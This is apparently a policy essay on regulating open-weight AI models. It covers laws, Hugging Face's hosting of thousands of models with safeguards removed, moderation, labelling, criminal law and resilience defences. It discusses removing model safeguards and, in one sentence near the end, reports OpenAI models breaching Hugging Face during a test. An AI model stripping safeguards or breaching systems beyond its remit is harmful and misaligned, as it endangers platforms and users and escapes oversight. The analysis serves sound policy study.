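In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government against restricting open weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks, comparing it with agreed warning signs, and acting if those signs appeared. This advice fits the marginal-risk argument, but some warning signs would appear only on private machines, where officials can't see them.

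The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to develop open models, partly so that other countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has since assessed Chinese open-weight models after their release. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main bills on advanced AI. California's SB 53 applies to open-weight models, but only to those above its compute threshold.

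The EU exempts the developer of a general-purpose model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

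The EU's exemption for open models makes little difference to the misuse of small ones, although critics might call it a loophole for dangerous models. Below the systemic-risk level, EU law does not require developers of either open or closed models to test for dangerous abilities. Ending the exemption would add paperwork about small models without making them harder to misuse.

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require some of these services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These duties do not apply to a person who runs a downloaded model alone, because that person is not offering a public service. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, list prohibited uses and tell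 users about their responsibilities, but this is guidance that a fraudster can ignore.

### Models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face

Hosting platforms have more power than most developers over what people can easily find. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, November 2026). WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a figure of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

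These counts depend on which labels a researcher searches for, so Casper's higher count of about 7,000 in late 2025 does not mean that the number has since fallen. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and those in the July count make up roughly 0.2% of them. Neither count measures how many people use the counted models or for what.

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models with safeguards removed, and that other people were advertising models for attacks. One group claimed to have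 tested its model by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others.

Besides deletion, Hugging Face describes several milder measures, including making a model less visible and requiring users to request access. Users must accept conditions before they can download one of the remaining GLM-5.3 versions. This may discourage a curious teenager, but a criminal can accept the conditions and download the model anyway.

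Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, but the report opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. Public reports let others add evidence, though they may deter people who fear retaliation. Enforcement has sometimes been slow. Thousands of image models of real people were still available more than a week after 404 Media reported on them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reports that only 3% of the image tools in AI Forensics' study had any moderation.

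### How researchers disagree about these models

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available models without safeguards naturally attract criminals. He acknowledged that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw that as different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. He also accepted that security professionals use such models to investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

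The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says that most demand comes from legitimate research, but there is no published count of users to check this against. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits do not justify the risk, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, wants a middle way that lets users customise models without removing every safeguard.

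In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain why platforms find it difficult to moderate the models they host. A model can contain illegal material and is also a general tool, so a moderator has to consider what somebody might do with it as well as what is in the file. The measures they discuss include licences, limits on access and automated moderation. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload altered models don't reliably keep the original licence's restrictions on use.

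GitHub, which hosts software code, prohibits AI projects designed to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges projects partly by how they are configured and marketed. It is more permissive about hacking tools that also have defensive uses, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

Hugging Face could fairly easily apply a similar rule to models advertised for crime. Uploaders could write blander descriptions, but inexperienced criminals would then find the models harder to locate. The platform could reasonably be stricter about tools for sexual abuse, which have few legitimate uses, than about hacking models that defenders also need.

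Under some proposals, platforms would check who downloads a model. Tse and colleagues say that distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models must take over identity checks and monitoring, since the developer no longer has a role. Checking everyone would be intrusive and expensive on a site with more than 18 million users, many of whom only want a small model for harmless work. A platform could limit the checks to the few models with serious hacking ability. Like removals, such checks don't affect existing copies and mainly stop people who won't look elsewhere.

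### Nvidia's planned purchase

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, as Huang (2026) announced in September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

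Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's processors. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but he sets out no new policy on models with safeguards removed. A company of Nvidia's size could easily pay for more moderators. It also sells the gaming cards that many people use to run models at home, so it benefits when the site offers a wide choice of models.

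### Legal duties on hosting platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company must let people report illegal content. It can become liable if it knows about such content and fails to act quickly, but governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores. A language model that no longer refuses requests is usually legal, unlike a file of child abuse images, so a report about such a model may not oblige the company to do anything.

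The EU has also moved towards banning apps that create fake nude images, as Engadget noted in July 2026. A tool with one obvious purpose is much easier to ban than a general language model.

Australia has gone further by setting safety standards that cover platforms distributing AI models. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about misuse. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This shows that one country's law can change a global platform's written rules. Uploaders may not comply, however, and the regulator's guide to the site, *Hugging Face*, still mentions reports of users uploading models that can produce harmful material.

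From 1 January 2027, a 2025 California law, AB 853, will prohibit hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system for download if the system does not add the hidden labels that the state requires. Those labels are for images, video and audio, so a site that hosts a text-only model appears to have nothing to check. The law also does not require sites to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

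The strongest objection to imposing duties on platforms is that they could remove useful models to protect themselves. A small platform can't examine every upload, and a large one might delete anything that a lawyer finds worrying. Limiting the duty to content the platform knows about, as the EU and California do, reduces this danger but also gives platforms some reason not to look closely.

### Labels on AI-written text

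Labelling rules try to tell readers that a machine wrote or made what they are seeing. The EU, California and China treat text differently.

| Law | Who has to act | What it requires for text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide AI systems | A mark that software can detect |
| EU AI Act | People and organisations that publish AI text about matters of public interest | A statement that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |
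| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users | Nothing, because the labels cover only images, video and audio |
| Chinese labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Online services, platforms and people who post AI content | A visible notice, plus hidden information in the file |

The EU's labelling duty was due to apply from August 2026, although the Commission had proposed giving existing systems more time. The AI Act generally exempts open-source AI systems, but not from this duty. The duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbot apps, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights may leave the labelling to whoever builds an app with them.

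California relies on licences to keep labels in place. A company must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the licensed system so that it no longer adds labels. This could work against an identifiable business, but someone who downloaded the model anonymously can keep using it without a licence.

China's labelling rules allow a hosted service to give a user unlabelled text on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. Nobody keeps such a record when a model runs locally. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, and they require anyone who posts AI content online to declare it. These duties apply whichever model produced the text, but a platform has little evidence that text is AI-generated if the file carries no label.

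CopyCop shows that labelling is a limited defence against deliberate deception. Its operators pretend to be local journalists, so they have every reason to omit a label, and a European regulator can't easily punish people in Moscow. Supporters of labelling can fairly reply that most people who publish AI text aren't propagandists, and that labels help readers understand what these people publish. But labelling may also lead readers to trust unlabelled text too much.

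### Criminal law

Fraud, blackmail and computer intrusion are crimes whether or not the offender used a model, so criminal law needs no special rule for local models. It applies equally to people who copied a model years ago.

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article for use in fraud, and it defines "article" to include programs and electronic data. Prosecutors could use this against someone who keeps a model on a laptop to write scam messages, but they would have to prove that purpose, because keeping the same model to write novels is legal.

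Legislation that the UK government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. It is one of the few rules that apply directly to a model file already on a private machine, and police don't have to show that the owner used the tool.

The offence covers only tools for making images, so it does not apply to a language model that writes abusive role-play. It also does not cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it. A broader offence would cover more of the dangerous files, but also many held by researchers and ordinary hobbyists. Even this narrow offence could deter useful safety testing, so the government added a way to authorise developers and child-protection groups to check whether models can produce illegal images.

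Criminal law works only if somebody discovers the crime. Police catch very few of the people behind international scams, and tougher sentences are unlikely to deter offenders who don't expect to be prosecuted. People who sell or share abusive tools are easier to find because they have to advertise. Prosecuting them can reduce the supply to people who lack the skill to make the tools themselves.

### Monitoring on the device

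A government could also require the phone or computer itself to detect misuse. The best-known precedent is Apple's 2021 plan to check iPhone photos against a list of known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its cloud service. Security researchers warned that governments could force Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

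Checking people's conversations with a language model would be more intrusive than Apple's software, which would have looked for matches with known images. Each conversation is new, so the checking software would have to interpret everything a person wrote. It would wrongly flag some novelists, doctors and people seeking help after abuse, and lawful users would lose much of their privacy.

Supporters of monitoring could limit the damage by keeping the results on the device and warning the user instead of informing the police. But a warning wouldn't stop a fraudster, and only a locked operating system on nearly every machine would keep people from switching to an unmonitored program.

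Developers could also encrypt the weights so that a model runs only when authorised hardware supplies a key. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising but say that nobody has demonstrated them on the most advanced models. Encryption would not affect the unencrypted files that people already have. It would also give whoever controls the keys power over every user, which would remove one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

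### Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as AI spreads, societies need to reduce the harm it causes as well as limit who has it. Societies can make harmful uses harder, block them when they happen, and help victims recover. These measures don't depend on finding the model, so they can also work against copies on private machines. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

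Login security has some of the strongest support. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) estimated that requiring a second proof of identity cut the risk of a break-in to Microsoft business accounts by about 99%, and by nearly as much when the attacker already had the password. The study was not a randomised trial. A more persuasive email does not by itself defeat the check, though some phishing sites can steal the second code.

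Training employees to recognise phishing has been much less effective. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. Better examples might help somewhat, as BIFOLD hopes, but an organisation should not depend on its staff spotting every fraudulent message.

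Banks can stop some scams at the payment stage. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into transferring money within the UK, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This repairs much of the harm and gives both banks a reason to question suspicious transfers. Customers may become careless if they expect a refund, though banks can refuse people who were grossly negligent, and making a claim is still distressing. The refunds do not cover cryptocurrency payments, which romance scammers often prefer.

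For biological threats, the equivalent bottleneck is the supply of synthetic DNA. Many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software. After they and the software's makers improved it, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is good evidence that defenders can repair a weakness once they find it, although the researchers tested computer designs without making the proteins. Screening also fails if a customer can buy from a supplier that doesn't check orders.

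Nvidia and other technology companies formed an alliance in July 2026 to promote defenders' use of open-weight models, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had breached Hugging Face during a test, according to Help Net Security. The alliance's formation does not show that security has improved. Mozilla's fix of a flaw reported by Epoch AI's researchers is stronger evidence, but it is a single success.

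The main objection to relying on resilience is that it moves the cost from developers to everyone else. A hospital has to pay for better security because somebody else released a hacking model. Governments could charge developers or fund the defences from taxes, but neither would make an old medical device easy to update. Societies will need these defences even if they restrict future releases, because people will keep using the models they have already downloaded.
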